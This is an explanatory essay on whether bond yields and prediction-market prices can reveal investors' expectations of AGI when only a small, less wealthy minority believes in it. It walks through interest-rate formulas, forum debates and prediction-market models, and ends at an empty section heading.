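# Can market prices reveal expectations of AGI when only a small minority of investors holds them?

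## What the question is and how beliefs enter prices

Economists often use bond and share prices to infer what investors expect about things such as inflation or a company's profits. Since early 2023, some have tried the same with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Some of the people building AI expect AGI within a few years and think it will raise economic growth far above anything on record. These economists start from the observation that long-term government bonds trade much as they would if nobody expected this.

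In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 31 March, the University of Virginia economist described a mismatch between beliefs in San Francisco and interest rates. He said people there are moving tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution is coming soon. The 30-year US real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) was 2.75% that morning, its highest in 20 or 25 years, but he thought it would be far higher if bond investors shared that belief.

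Investors may have considered the case for near-term AGI and rejected it. Their judgement would then be some evidence against it, since they lose money when they are wrong. Or the belief may be so rare among people with capital that it could not have affected prices, whether or not it is correct. A trader of global interest rates at a large hedge fund suggested this second explanation in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that began the debate. The trader wrote that nobody in rates markets talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth.

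If the belief really is that rare among the wealthy, low yields are almost no evidence about whether AGI is coming. Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within 15 years. Suppose also that yields would stay low 99% of the time if AGI were not coming, but only 20% of the time if it were, because well-informed investors would usually anticipate it. Low yields should then lower that person's estimate to about 17%. But if so few investors hold the belief that yields would stay low 95% of the time even with AGI coming, the estimate should fall only to 49%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the two sides are roughly arguing over whether the estimate should fall to 17% or 49%.

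### AGI and transformative AI

Some of the confusion is over what "AGI" means. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's model Astra had achieved AGI, and Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang had earlier defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Researchers more widely cite a definition that requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Halperin told Roytburg that the models are astounding but that nobody has achieved AGI by this standard.

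Economists mostly avoid the dispute about AGI by asking about transformative AI, which they tend to define by its effects. Chow and colleagues mean AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and their calculations assume it produces either growth of 30% a year or human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set a lower bar of a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. Caleb Maresca of New York University defines it by ability instead, as AI that could automate most human labour, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

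The differences between these definitions matter for prices. An investor could accept Huang's announcement, expect the economy to keep growing at 2% or 3% a year for decades, and have no reason to sell bonds. Bond yields can be evidence only about AI that changes how rich people expect to be or how long they expect to live.

### Prices, yields and real interest rates

An asset's price is what people will pay today for the payments it will bring them later. They pay less than the sum of those payments, partly because the money may never come and partly because a dollar in thirty years is usually worth less to them than a dollar now. Andrews and Farboodi give the standard formula, which for an asset that pays out once is

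price = E(M × Y)

Here Y is the payment and M, the discount factor, is the value today of one dollar received in a particular future. E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. News about AI can change a share's price through Y, because it changes the profits people expect, and also through M, possibly in the opposite direction. A safe bond that pays one dollar on a fixed date has a Y of 1, so its price is E(M). Bond prices are therefore easier to interpret, because news about AI can affect them only through M.

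A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns by holding it to the end. For a bond that makes a single payment of one dollar after *h* years,

yield = price^(−1/h) − 1

so that a high price means a low yield. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs about $44 at a yield of 2.75%. If the yield rises by three percentage points, the price drops to about $19. Small changes in a long-term yield are large changes in somebody's wealth, which is one reason to think that people pay attention to them.

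An ordinary bond fixes its payments in dollars, so its buyers want compensation for the inflation they expect, and the yield combines that compensation with the real interest rate. The US Treasury raises what it owes on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) in step with consumer prices, so holders get back a fixed amount of purchasing power and the yield is already a real rate. If a ten-year Treasury bond yields 5% and a ten-year TIPS yields 2.5%, investors expect inflation of very roughly 2.5% a year. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that risk premiums and thin trading distort the yields of inflation-linked bonds, but they use the raw yields because they trust statistical estimates of expected inflation even less. This choice limits their data, which start in 1999 for the United States and in 1985 for Britain.

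Beliefs about AGI get into a bond's price through M. Someone who expects to be far richer in thirty years, or dead, has little use for a dollar that arrives then and so less reason to lend one now; when many people feel that way, borrowers have to offer higher yields. At the extreme M falls to zero. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this could happen after a human extinction, when nobody is left to spend the money, and equally in an economy so abundant that nobody needs it. Suppose every investor came to put a 50% probability on one or the other within thirty years, and nothing else changed. The $44 bond would lose half its price, and its yield would go from 2.75% to about 5.2%. (Something else probably would change. People who feel less certain about the future tend to save more as a precaution, and that pushes yields down.)

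### Short selling and the efficient market hypothesis

An investor who thinks a bond is overpriced but doesn't own it can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and later buying it back to return to the lender. Anyone who did this with the $44 bond shortly before real yields rose by three points would buy it back for $19 and keep $25, less fees. If yields fell by one point instead, buying it back would cost $59, for a loss of $15, and the lender might well demand more collateral in the meantime. Chow and colleagues suggested this kind of trade to readers who expect AGI soon, using a fund that holds long-dated TIPS. They noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about being short 30-year government bonds. Without short selling, investors who think an asset is overpriced could only decline to own it, and the people who liked it most would set its price.

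Short selling is a large part of why many economists accept the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market without additional information. Investors who spot an overpriced bond can profit by selling it short, and their selling lowers the price until no profit remains.

The efficient market hypothesis is a weaker claim than it sounds. Chow and colleagues, who rely on it, grant that the current price of anything is almost certainly wrong, but argue that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower. Nobody can test the hypothesis by itself, because showing that investors mispriced a bond requires a model of the correct price, and if the market price differs from the model's, the model may be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama described this problem in 1970. It is particularly awkward for AGI because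 economists do not agree on the model that connects belief in AGI with bond yields.

The EMH also assumes that investors benefit financially from being right. A reply on the same forum in April 2023, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that a bet on early AGI only ties up an investor's money until it no longer matters, because the investor is either dead or too rich to need it. If so, a market could be efficient in the sense that nobody is passing up a useful profit, even though its prices don't reflect something a few investors know.

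### Whose belief a price reflects

The formula for a price contains a single expectation, but the millions of people in a market disagree. Chow and colleagues suggest, as a crude approximation, thinking of prices as reflecting a wealth-weighted average of investors' expectations, in which each investor's view counts in proportion to the money behind it.

If all investors put a 50% chance on extinction or limitless abundance within thirty years, the yield on the same bond rises by about 2.4 percentage points, as above. If investors with a twentieth of the money put 50% on it and everyone else puts zero, the weighted average is 2.5%, so the price falls by about a dollar and the yield rises by about nine basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). That rise would be impossible to identify among ordinary yield movements. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real yield rose by about 200 basis points,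 which Chow and colleagues themselves attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Simple averaging may not be the right description, however, since a convinced minority might bet more heavily than its share of wealth suggests, or other investors might watch it and learn.

It helps to keep apart some questions that people often run together:

- What does the average dollar believe about AGI?
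- Do some investors believe something quite different?
- Is the belief true?

A price is evidence, at most, of investors' average belief, weighted by the money they invest. The yield in the example would be the same if every investor gave AGI a 2.5% probability, so it cannot distinguish a convinced minority from a market where everyone is very slightly worried. Identifying the minority requires looking at what particular investors say and hold. Inferring the truth from the average belief requires a further assumption, either that money has already flowed to the people who judge such things well, or that those people have had both the means and the motive to push the price to where they think it belongs. That assumption is plausible for next quarter's corporate earnings, but it needs an argument for an event that has never happened and may be decades away.

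The qualifier "at most" is needed because yields also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of AGI. Heavy borrowing to build data centres, for example, can raise yields even if every lender expects ordinary growth. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that real yields in the major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade by August 2026, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. A month later, just after the chief executive of Anthropic had called for slower AI development, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* advised bond investors to worry first about government debt, oil and inflation.

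### The 2023 exchange and the views that came out of it

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers expected AGI soon. The 30-year US real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%. The three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were making an enormous mistake and anyone who knew better could bet on higher rates. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that readers who already knew how few people, including the wealthy and influential, expected AGI soon should not change their own forecasts at all because of the yields. Carl Shulman, who was investing on the expectation of rapid AI progress, agreed with Shah. The economists' side replied that market efficiency had never depended on majority opinion.

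Some argue that prices reflect the views of the best-informed investors, because those investors have the most to gain from trading, and that low yields are therefore evidence against early AGI. Shah and Shulman argue that a small minority cannot move prices while a much richer majority is ready to trade against it.

More recently, some economists have argued that bond yields would not reveal AGI expectations even if many investors held them. In Maresca's model, as the abstract on Marginal Revolution describes it, AGI speeds up growth dramatically and the safe interest rate falls. If he is right, a low yield does not reveal even investors' average belief, weighted by the money they invest, and the number who expect AGI makes little difference to what we can infer.

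## The view that prices reflect the best-informed investors

Chow and colleagues use a standard economic formula to turn beliefs about AI into an interest rate, and most of their numbers follow directly from it. Their argument also depends on the claim that the rate reflects the beliefs of the people who know most, and that claim drew most of the criticism.

### The interest-rate formula

Take someone deciding whether to spend one more dollar this year or to lend it and spend the proceeds next year. At a real interest rate *r* she will have 1 + *r* dollars to spend, after inflation. If lending were clearly the better choice, she and others like her would lend more, and the rate would fall. If spending were better, they would lend less, and it would rise. The rate settles where the two choices are worth the same to her:

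value of a dollar today = β × s × (1 + r) × E(value of a dollar next year)

Here β is a number slightly below 1 that stands for her impatience, *s* is the probability that she is alive next year, and E is again the average over possible futures.

An extra dollar is worth less to her the more she already spends. Economists usually assume that its value is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is her yearly spending and γ measures how much she dislikes uneven spending. With a γ of 1, doubling her spending halves the value of one more dollar, and with a γ of 2 it cuts the value to a quarter. If she knows that her spending will grow at a rate *g*, the value of a dollar shrinks by a factor of e^(−γg) over the year. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

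r = ρ + d + γg

where ρ is impatience (−ln β) and *d* is very nearly the yearly risk of death (−ln s), provided the risk is small. Chow and colleagues treat the whole economy as one such person, so *d* becomes the yearly risk of human extinction and *g* the growth of total consumption. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, usually with the risk of death folded into ρ.

So far she knows how fast her spending will grow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, add a term for uncertainty. If growth follows a bell curve around *g* with variance V, then

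r = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²V

The last term captures precautionary saving. It is negative because a dollar is worth most in the futures where she turns out poor. (Anyone reading both versions should know that σ in the post is the γ used here, while σ in the paper is 1/γ.)

The post sets impatience at 1% and γ at 1. Leaving uncertainty aside, the formula then gives:

- for 2% growth and no risk of extinction, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3%;
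- for 30% growth and no risk of extinction, 1 + 0 + 30 = 31%;
- for 2% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5%.

A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds up to a 45% chance within thirty years, yet it raises the real interest rate by only two points, as much as two extra points of growth would. To show why the risk raises the rate, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at a real rate of zero, she expects to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. She wants to borrow until the rate reaches 100%.

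AI that makes everyone rich and AI that kills everyone therefore move the rate in the same direction, the first through *g* and the second through *d*. The three economists favor bonds mainly for this reason. They set share prices aside because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise or lower their prices.

The uncertainty term could be a problem for Chow and colleagues. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5% but also raises the standard deviation of growth from 2 points to 20. The interest rate then rises by about one point if γ is 1, but falls by nearly two if γ is 2. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently risky shock can lower the rate. They also note that fast growth would leave the rate unchanged if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others, or if new goods kept an extra dollar valuable however rich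 everyone became. In both cases the risk of extinction would still raise the rate. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the same step in the argument, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing", and in models such as Maresca's, rates fall.

### What AI forecasts implied for the 30-year rate

A believer in AGI should expect the rate on a 30-year bond to be well below 31%, because nobody expects 30% growth to start tomorrow. If everyone knew that growth would stay at 2% for twenty years and then jump to 30%, growth would average 11.3% over the thirty years, and the 30-year rate would be 12.3%. If investors instead gave that future a 50% chance and otherwise expected 2% growth throughout, the rate would be about 5.1%, well below the midpoint between 3% and 12.3%. This is because the promise of a dollar in thirty years is worth about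 41 cents today if growth stays at 2% and about 2 cents if it jumps, so the future with ordinary growth accounts for nearly all of the bond's price.

Chow and colleagues did this calculation with a published forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They smoothed her numbers into a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. In their model, transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. They also tested more and less aggressive versions of the forecast.

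| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate | Implied 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 15.8% |

The actual rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. No real rate in the data had gone above 5%.

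In the table, the yearly probability of transformative AI adds almost one for one to the interest rate, just as a risk of extinction does, because at 30% growth a future dollar soon becomes nearly worthless even if humanity survives. A 50% chance within five years is roughly 13% a year and adds 13 percentage points, while a 50% chance within ten years is a little under 7% a year and adds 6.5. For the same reason, raising the probability that the AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Because the predicted rate is nearly the same for utopia and extinction, the argument doesn't depend on anyone's view of how dangerous AI is.

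The weak point is the first row, where the model gives a real rate of 2.8% with no AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. The three economists say that such overprediction is a known problem with simple models of this kind, that adding precautionary saving would lower the level, and that the informative quantity is the three-point gap between Cotra's timelines and no AI. That is reasonable, but the market shows only the level of the rate. Inferring investors' beliefs from it requires knowing what the rate would have been if nobody had thought about AI. If the actual rate reflected no expectation of AI, which is the most natural guess, the model's figure is more than a point too high. That error is as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance by 2043, though it is small next to 6.5 or 13 points. Chow and colleagues also made their strongest claim about timelines of ten years or less, which they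 said markets were "decisively rejecting". About the next 30 to 50 years, they said only that markets did not seem to put particularly high odds on transformative AI.

They also tested the result by adding a 20% chance, which they considered unrealistically high, that the economy stops growing by 2053. Cotra's timelines still added 2.1 points.

### The evidence that growth raises real rates

The formula might be wrong about actual people, so Chow and colleagues also looked for the relationship in data. Their post plots the yields of inflation-linked bonds against economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates preceded faster growth. But British data at the 20-year horizon start in 1986, which leaves fewer than two separate 20-year periods by 2022, and the American data are shorter still. The economists list among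 their caveats that the periods overlap and that growth in the four countries moves together. An ageing population could also have pulled down both growth and rates.

The 2023 draft of the paper has a better test, which compares real rates with the growth forecasters expected at the time. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. To measure real rates, the economists used yields on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries. For a larger group, drawn from a survey of 89 countries, they took the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted the inflation forecasters expected. In both cases they subtracted an estimate of government default risk, based on the price of insurance against default.

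The table gives the slopes they found. Each slope is how many percentage points higher the real rate was when expected growth was one point higher.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth / GDP growth | Observations | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation: consumption growth / GDP growth | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 / 0.60 | 396–418 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 1,704–2,036 |
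| Change between surveys | 0.50 / 0.99 | 370–389 | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1,636–1,945 |
| Two-year change | 0.44 / 0.41 | 284–293 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 1,326–1,546 |
| Five-year change | 0.63 / 0.40 | 183 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 890–1,009 |

Every slope is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Each slope is an estimate of γ, which measures how much people dislike uneven spending. The slopes average 0.53 in the regressions on changes, which Chow and colleagues trust more than those on levels. That is about half the value the post assumed. With γ at 0.53, the worked example for 30% growth would produce a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, still far above any rate in the data.

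The direction of the relationship is fairly convincing, but its application to AI is less so. Expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in how real rates changed. The economists also dropped observations where expected growth had moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep out noise from volatile periods, though they report that the signs don't change if those observations stay in. The regressions therefore mostly show how bond investors respond when forecasters revise growth from, say, 2.1% to 2.3%, and extending the result to 30% growth relies on theory.

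Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies measured expected inflation, usually by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, American prices had risen 3.7% over the year. A simple extrapolation would have projected another 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. They also argue that short-term rates are misleading because the causation runs from rates to growth. A central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth for a year or two. This is a good reason to look at rates for ten years or longer.

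The abstract of the 2023 draft claims that higher growth expectations *cause* higher real rates. The section meant to test causation, using announcements of new patents as surprise news about growth, contained only the words "In progress". The paper has since changed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in a study of American interest rates for the Brookings Institution, cite a 2026 working paper version titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi describe its main empirical finding as a positive cross-country correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

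There is almost no way to test the effect of extinction risk directly, since nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. The economists turned instead to studies of people who learned that they would live longer or shorter lives. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they provide little evidence about whether a fund manager who reads about AI risk will sell bonds. The Cold War would be a closer parallel, but the economists summarized that evidence inconsistently. In their post, they wrote that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In their paper, they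 wrote that a higher perceived risk went with more saving in some surveys and less in a comparison across countries.

### "Market prices are not a democracy"

Rohin Shah objected that almost nobody with money expected AGI soon. One of the three economists replied in the comments that "market prices are not a democracy". The most knowledgeable traders have the most to gain from trading, so they are the ones who trade, and their expectations of growth or extinction determine the price.

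The argument's force comes from the size of the possible gain. At a yield of 1.6%, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs about $62. At 5.9%, the rate implied by Cotra's timelines, it costs about $18. An investor who was sure that others would come to accept the higher rate could sell the bond short and keep $44 of every $62. Chow and colleagues estimated the total possible gain for the American government bond market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds, whose value would fall by roughly 4% for each one-point rise in rates, so a three-point rise would reduce it by about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for slightly more than half of that sensitivity. Counting only those bonds and rounding down, they estimated $1 trillion.

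The economists' side argued that it hardly matters that most traders have never thought about AGI, because so much money is at stake. A reader who defended the post argued that people have a large incentive to look for important probabilities they are ignoring, so a market that ignores one is as surprising as a market that gets one wrong. On this view, the general public matters even less. The paper cites a model in which households are completely short-sighted but financial investors look ahead, and the interest rate still reflects what is coming.

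Carl Shulman thought the investors who expect AGI had too little money to outbid everyone else. Economists on the other side answered that, by this argument, prices could never reflect news that only a few people know at first, and that prices can change without much trading. If a company announces at midnight that its factory has burned down, its shares open lower in the morning, before anyone has sold, because no buyer will pay yesterday's price. One reply to Shulman cited the no-trade theorem, which concerns rational investors who start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned. When one of them offers to sell, the others infer that he knows something and lower their own estimates, so the price can fall even if no trade takes place.

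Shulman had also mentioned betting markets on the 2020 American election, where partisan money outweighed that of better-informed bettors. The reply was that government bond markets are orders of magnitude larger, and that the rules of sites like PredictIt limit each trader to a few hundred dollars and make it hard to bet against a popular outcome. A hedge fund has no reason to hire analysts for such small stakes, but it does for Treasury bonds, so easy profits in that market are rare.

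These replies are strong arguments against the idea that prices give every investor's view equal weight, but weaker reasons to think that the price already reflected the believers' view. The burned factory moves the share price because everyone accepts the news. The no-trade theorem assumes that other investors think a seller might know better than they do, but an investor who thinks that people selling bonds over AGI take science fiction too seriously will buy from them. A large market attracts more skilled traders, but moving its prices also takes more money.

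The economists also describe prices in two ways that are in some tension. In the post, they say prices reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' expectations, while in the comments they say the most knowledgeable traders determine the price. When the believers hold a twentieth of the money, the first description implies a change of a few basis points and the second could imply more than two percentage points. The post gives some examples of prices that seemed to reflect what only a few people knew, including the share prices of lithium producers after hydrogen bomb tests. In another example, investors seem to have identified the company responsible for the Challenger space shuttle explosion before any official finding. In that case, there was a definite fact to discover, and an inquiry was going to settle it.

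### Long timelines or a large mispricing

Chow and colleagues left open whether AGI timelines are long or markets are badly mispriced. They thought long timelines were the more reasonable starting assumption, since people who bet against markets usually lose. They called their argument the best existing evidence on timelines from an outside view, meaning one that requires no expertise in AI, but recommended weighing it alongside other models.

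They suggested that people who preferred the second reading could, as an alternative to shorting bonds, borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research. Borrowing has the advantage that it doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. They also conceded that a bet on rates could fail even if the belief behind it was right, because the market might move the wrong way first or a misaligned AI might kill everyone overnight, before prices reacted.

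Shulman could accept the second reading, since he thought markets were underpricing rapid AI progress and was betting on that progress through shares. He and Shah rejected only the inference from low interest rates to longer timelines.

In the March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin stated the conclusion more narrowly, as a gut check on the most extreme scenario. He said that growth of 30%, or even 10% or more, would push up interest rates a lot if investors expected it soon, and that a 30-year real rate of 2.75% was within historical norms. Growth of 5% would be astounding, he said, higher than the roughly 4% of the late 1990s, but it would be hard to detect from interest rates. Long-term rates had already risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and monetary policy. He also thought that borrowing by AI companies was probably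 already pushing rates up, and that a rapid acceleration in growth was quite possible in the long run, perhaps twenty years away.

That concession also applies to the 2023 model. With the post's γ of 1, lasting growth of 5% instead of 2% adds three points to the real rate, about as much as Cotra's timelines did in that model. If a rise that size is hard to interpret, so is the effect of Cotra's timelines, and only the much shorter timelines would produce a clear signal. For example, the 2.75% rate that Halperin quoted is almost exactly what the 2023 model predicts if nobody expects transformative AI. But it is also 1.15 points higher than at the end of 2022, about the rise the model predicts if investors had since gone from no belief in transformative AI to a 20% chance of it by 2043.

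## The view that a small minority cannot move prices

One of the economists told Rohin Shah that the most knowledgeable traders determine the price. Shah asked the economist to describe a possible world in which market prices indicate AGI within 30 years, although expecting this is a very contrarian position even among hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires. Shah did not think such a world could exist. He argued that if the believers made the trades that Chow and colleagues recommended, everyone else would make the opposite trades with more money, and he asked what, concretely, would stop them.

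Shah was comfortable disagreeing with most of humanity about AGI. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, he wrote that the arguments seemed solid to him and that people who work on AGI had thought about the question much harder than everyone else. He expected prices to move once the rest of the world agreed, though he could not say when.

Chow and colleagues give an example that looks like the kind Shah asked for. They report that the share price of lithium producers rose 461% after hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, before there was any public information that the bombs used lithium. Few investors can have known. But most of the people who sold lithium shares presumably had no opinion about what goes into a hydrogen bomb, so they had no particular reason to keep selling as the price climbed. Investors who have heard the case for AGI and think it is nonsense do have a reason to keep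 selling if believers push prices up.

It makes little difference if, as one commenter on the post suspected, most traders have never considered AGI. A fund manager who values a chipmaker by its expected earnings will sell when the shares become expensive relative to those earnings, whatever the buyer's reasons, so she can trade against investors who expect AGI without knowing they exist.

### A trillion dollars of believers

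Carl Shulman illustrated the argument by supposing that investors with $1 trillion expected AGI soon, which he thought was probably an overestimate. He argued that they would buy shares in chip, cloud and AI companies rather than bet on interest rates, because shares offered more profit for the capital tied up. But at the prices of the time, they could buy only a small fraction of those industries, and a larger pool of investors would be happy to sell to them if prices rose much further.

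Other commenters supplied market values for January 2023. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were worth about $6 trillion together, the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index about $33 trillion, and all the world's wealth about $460 trillion. So $1 trillion would have bought a sixth of the four technology companies, or 3% of the index. By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had reached $5 trillion and Microsoft and Apple about $4 trillion each, and the same sum would have bought only a thirteenth of those three. (Believers who already owned such shares would have grown richer too.)

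One commenter pointed out that adding a dollar to a company's market value can take much less than a dollar of purchases, because the new price applies to every share, including those not traded. Shulman agreed that prices can move with little trading when nobody wants to take the other side, but in this case he expected plenty of investors to sell as prices rose relative to earnings.

He also answered the objection that the 2020 election markets were too small and restricted to be a fair comparison. Prices were also wrong on cryptocurrency betting sites without PredictIt's limits, he wrote, and some people made hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars there, although the hassle of trading probably kept institutions away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, gave the much larger example of the 2008 financial crisis. Some traders foresaw it and made huge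 profits, but they couldn't move enough money to shift the wider market beforehand. These cases show that a correct minority can fail to move a price for a while. They are little help in estimating how often this happens, because people remember the minorities that turned out to be right.

### A contract that pays if AGI arrives

How far a minority moves a price depends on how much each side is willing to bet as the price changes. The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date and nothing otherwise. Suppose most investors think the chance of this is 3%, and a minority thinks it is 50%.

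Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, solve this problem for traders with logarithmic utility, the same as a γ of 1 in the interest-rate formula. Take a trader with wealth *y* who thinks the probability is *q*, and call the price π. If she buys *x* contracts, she ends up with y + x(1 − π) if AGI arrives and y − xπ if it does not. She chooses *x* to maximise

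q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ)

and the answer is

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

A negative *x* means that she sells contracts. Her bet is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so the *x*'s of all traders must add up to zero. Since π(1 − π) is the same for everybody, this happens only when

π = sum of (y × q) / sum of y

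which is the wealth-weighted belief that Chow and colleagues mention as a crude approximation. For this contract and these traders, it is exact. If the minority has 2% of the money, the price is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 3%, or 3.9 cents. If it has 10% of the money, the price is 7.7 cents.

At a price of 3.9 cents, a believer with $100 spends $48 on contracts, and will have about $1,270 if AGI arrives and $52 if it doesn't. A sceptic with $100 gains about $1 if AGI doesn't arrive and loses $24 if it does. Although the believers bet about half their wealth, they raise the price by less than a cent, because the sceptics have $49 for every $1 the believers have. The sceptics ask for slightly more than 3 cents only because they could lose about a quarter of their wealth.

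Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, got a different result by assuming different traders. His traders each have a fixed budget and care only about their average winnings, not about risk. Those who think the contract is underpriced spend their whole budget on it, and those who think it is overpriced spend theirs on the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. One of each contract costs $1 in total, and π of that is the price of the first. The price must therefore equal the share of the traders' money held by those who think the contract is underpriced.

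With these traders, a minority with 2% of the money leaves the price at 3 cents. At any higher price, only the believers would buy, and 2% of the money cannot support a price above 2 cents. At exactly 3 cents the majority is indifferent, and some of it buys alongside the believers. A minority with 10% of the money raises the price to 10 cents, more than in the logarithmic case. The price would be the same whether its members thought the chance of AGI was 11% or 99%, because their beliefs affect the price only by determining which side they take.

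The two models disagree about which minority matters, and which is more realistic depends on how real traders behave. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case a worst-case scenario, because people rarely bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. They compared prices on a real betting market with the estimates of about 1,300 contest players, who gave each team's chance of winning in every American football game of a season. The prices fitted best if bettors were considerably more cautious than logarithmic utility implies, with a γ of 5. A similar comparison between a consumer survey and share options suggested a γ of 1 or 2. They warn that neither comparison is a robust way to measure risk aversion.

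Their demand formula also gives a price for a γ of 3, between these estimates. The table compares it with the other two cases.

| Traders | Minority with 2% of the money | Minority with 10% of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | 3.9 cents | 7.7 cents |
| More cautious (γ = 3) | 3.4 cents | 5.1 cents |
| Indifferent to risk, fixed budgets | 3.0 cents | 10.0 cents |

The minority has less influence here when traders are more cautious. A believer who would otherwise have bet half her wealth bets much less of it, and the sceptics need only small bets to absorb what she buys.

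Wolfers and Zitzewitz conclude that prices are usually close to the average belief, often within a percentage point. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and the average belief that would explain this price was between 54% and 59% under every assumption they tried. But they found larger gaps when prices are close to zero or a dollar and when beliefs differ widely, and they caution that prices may not track the average belief when traders fall into two opposed camps. A contract on early AGI would have all of these features. The difference between a price of 5.1 cents and an average belief of 7.7% is large enough to matter when judging whether investors take AGI seriously.

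Manski's model allows a wider gap still. Suppose the price is π, so that a share π of the money thinks the contract is underpriced. The average belief is lowest if those traders think the probability is barely above π and everyone else thinks it is zero, which makes the average π × π. It is highest if they are certain of the event and everyone else thinks its probability is just below π, which makes the average π + (1 − π)π. The average belief must therefore lie between

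π² and 2π − π²

A price of 3 cents is compatible with any average belief between 0.09% and 5.9%, and a price of 10 cents with any between 1% and 19%. In percentage points, the range is narrowest near zero and one, as Manski points out, while a price of 50 cents is compatible with anything from 25% to 75%. For a rare and enormous event, the ratio between the top and bottom of the range matters more, and at 3 cents the top is about 66 times the bottom. Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it after seeing it.

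Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper something of a red herring. It argued that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief, only that it was a good and perhaps the best predictor of the event, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what people know. This is a fair defence of election markets, where anyone can compare hundreds of past prices with the outcomes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that weighting beliefs by wealth might even help, because people with a history of accurate judgements may have become richer. Neither point applies easily to AGI, because nobody has a record of pricing it correctly or has grown rich by being right about its date.

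Shah's position follows almost directly from the logarithmic model. Anyone who knows what investors believe and how much money each of them has can calculate the price, so looking it up adds nothing. Someone who knows only that the belief is unusual could still learn from the price how much money its holders have, if the effect is large enough to see.

### The effect of the same minority on a bond yield

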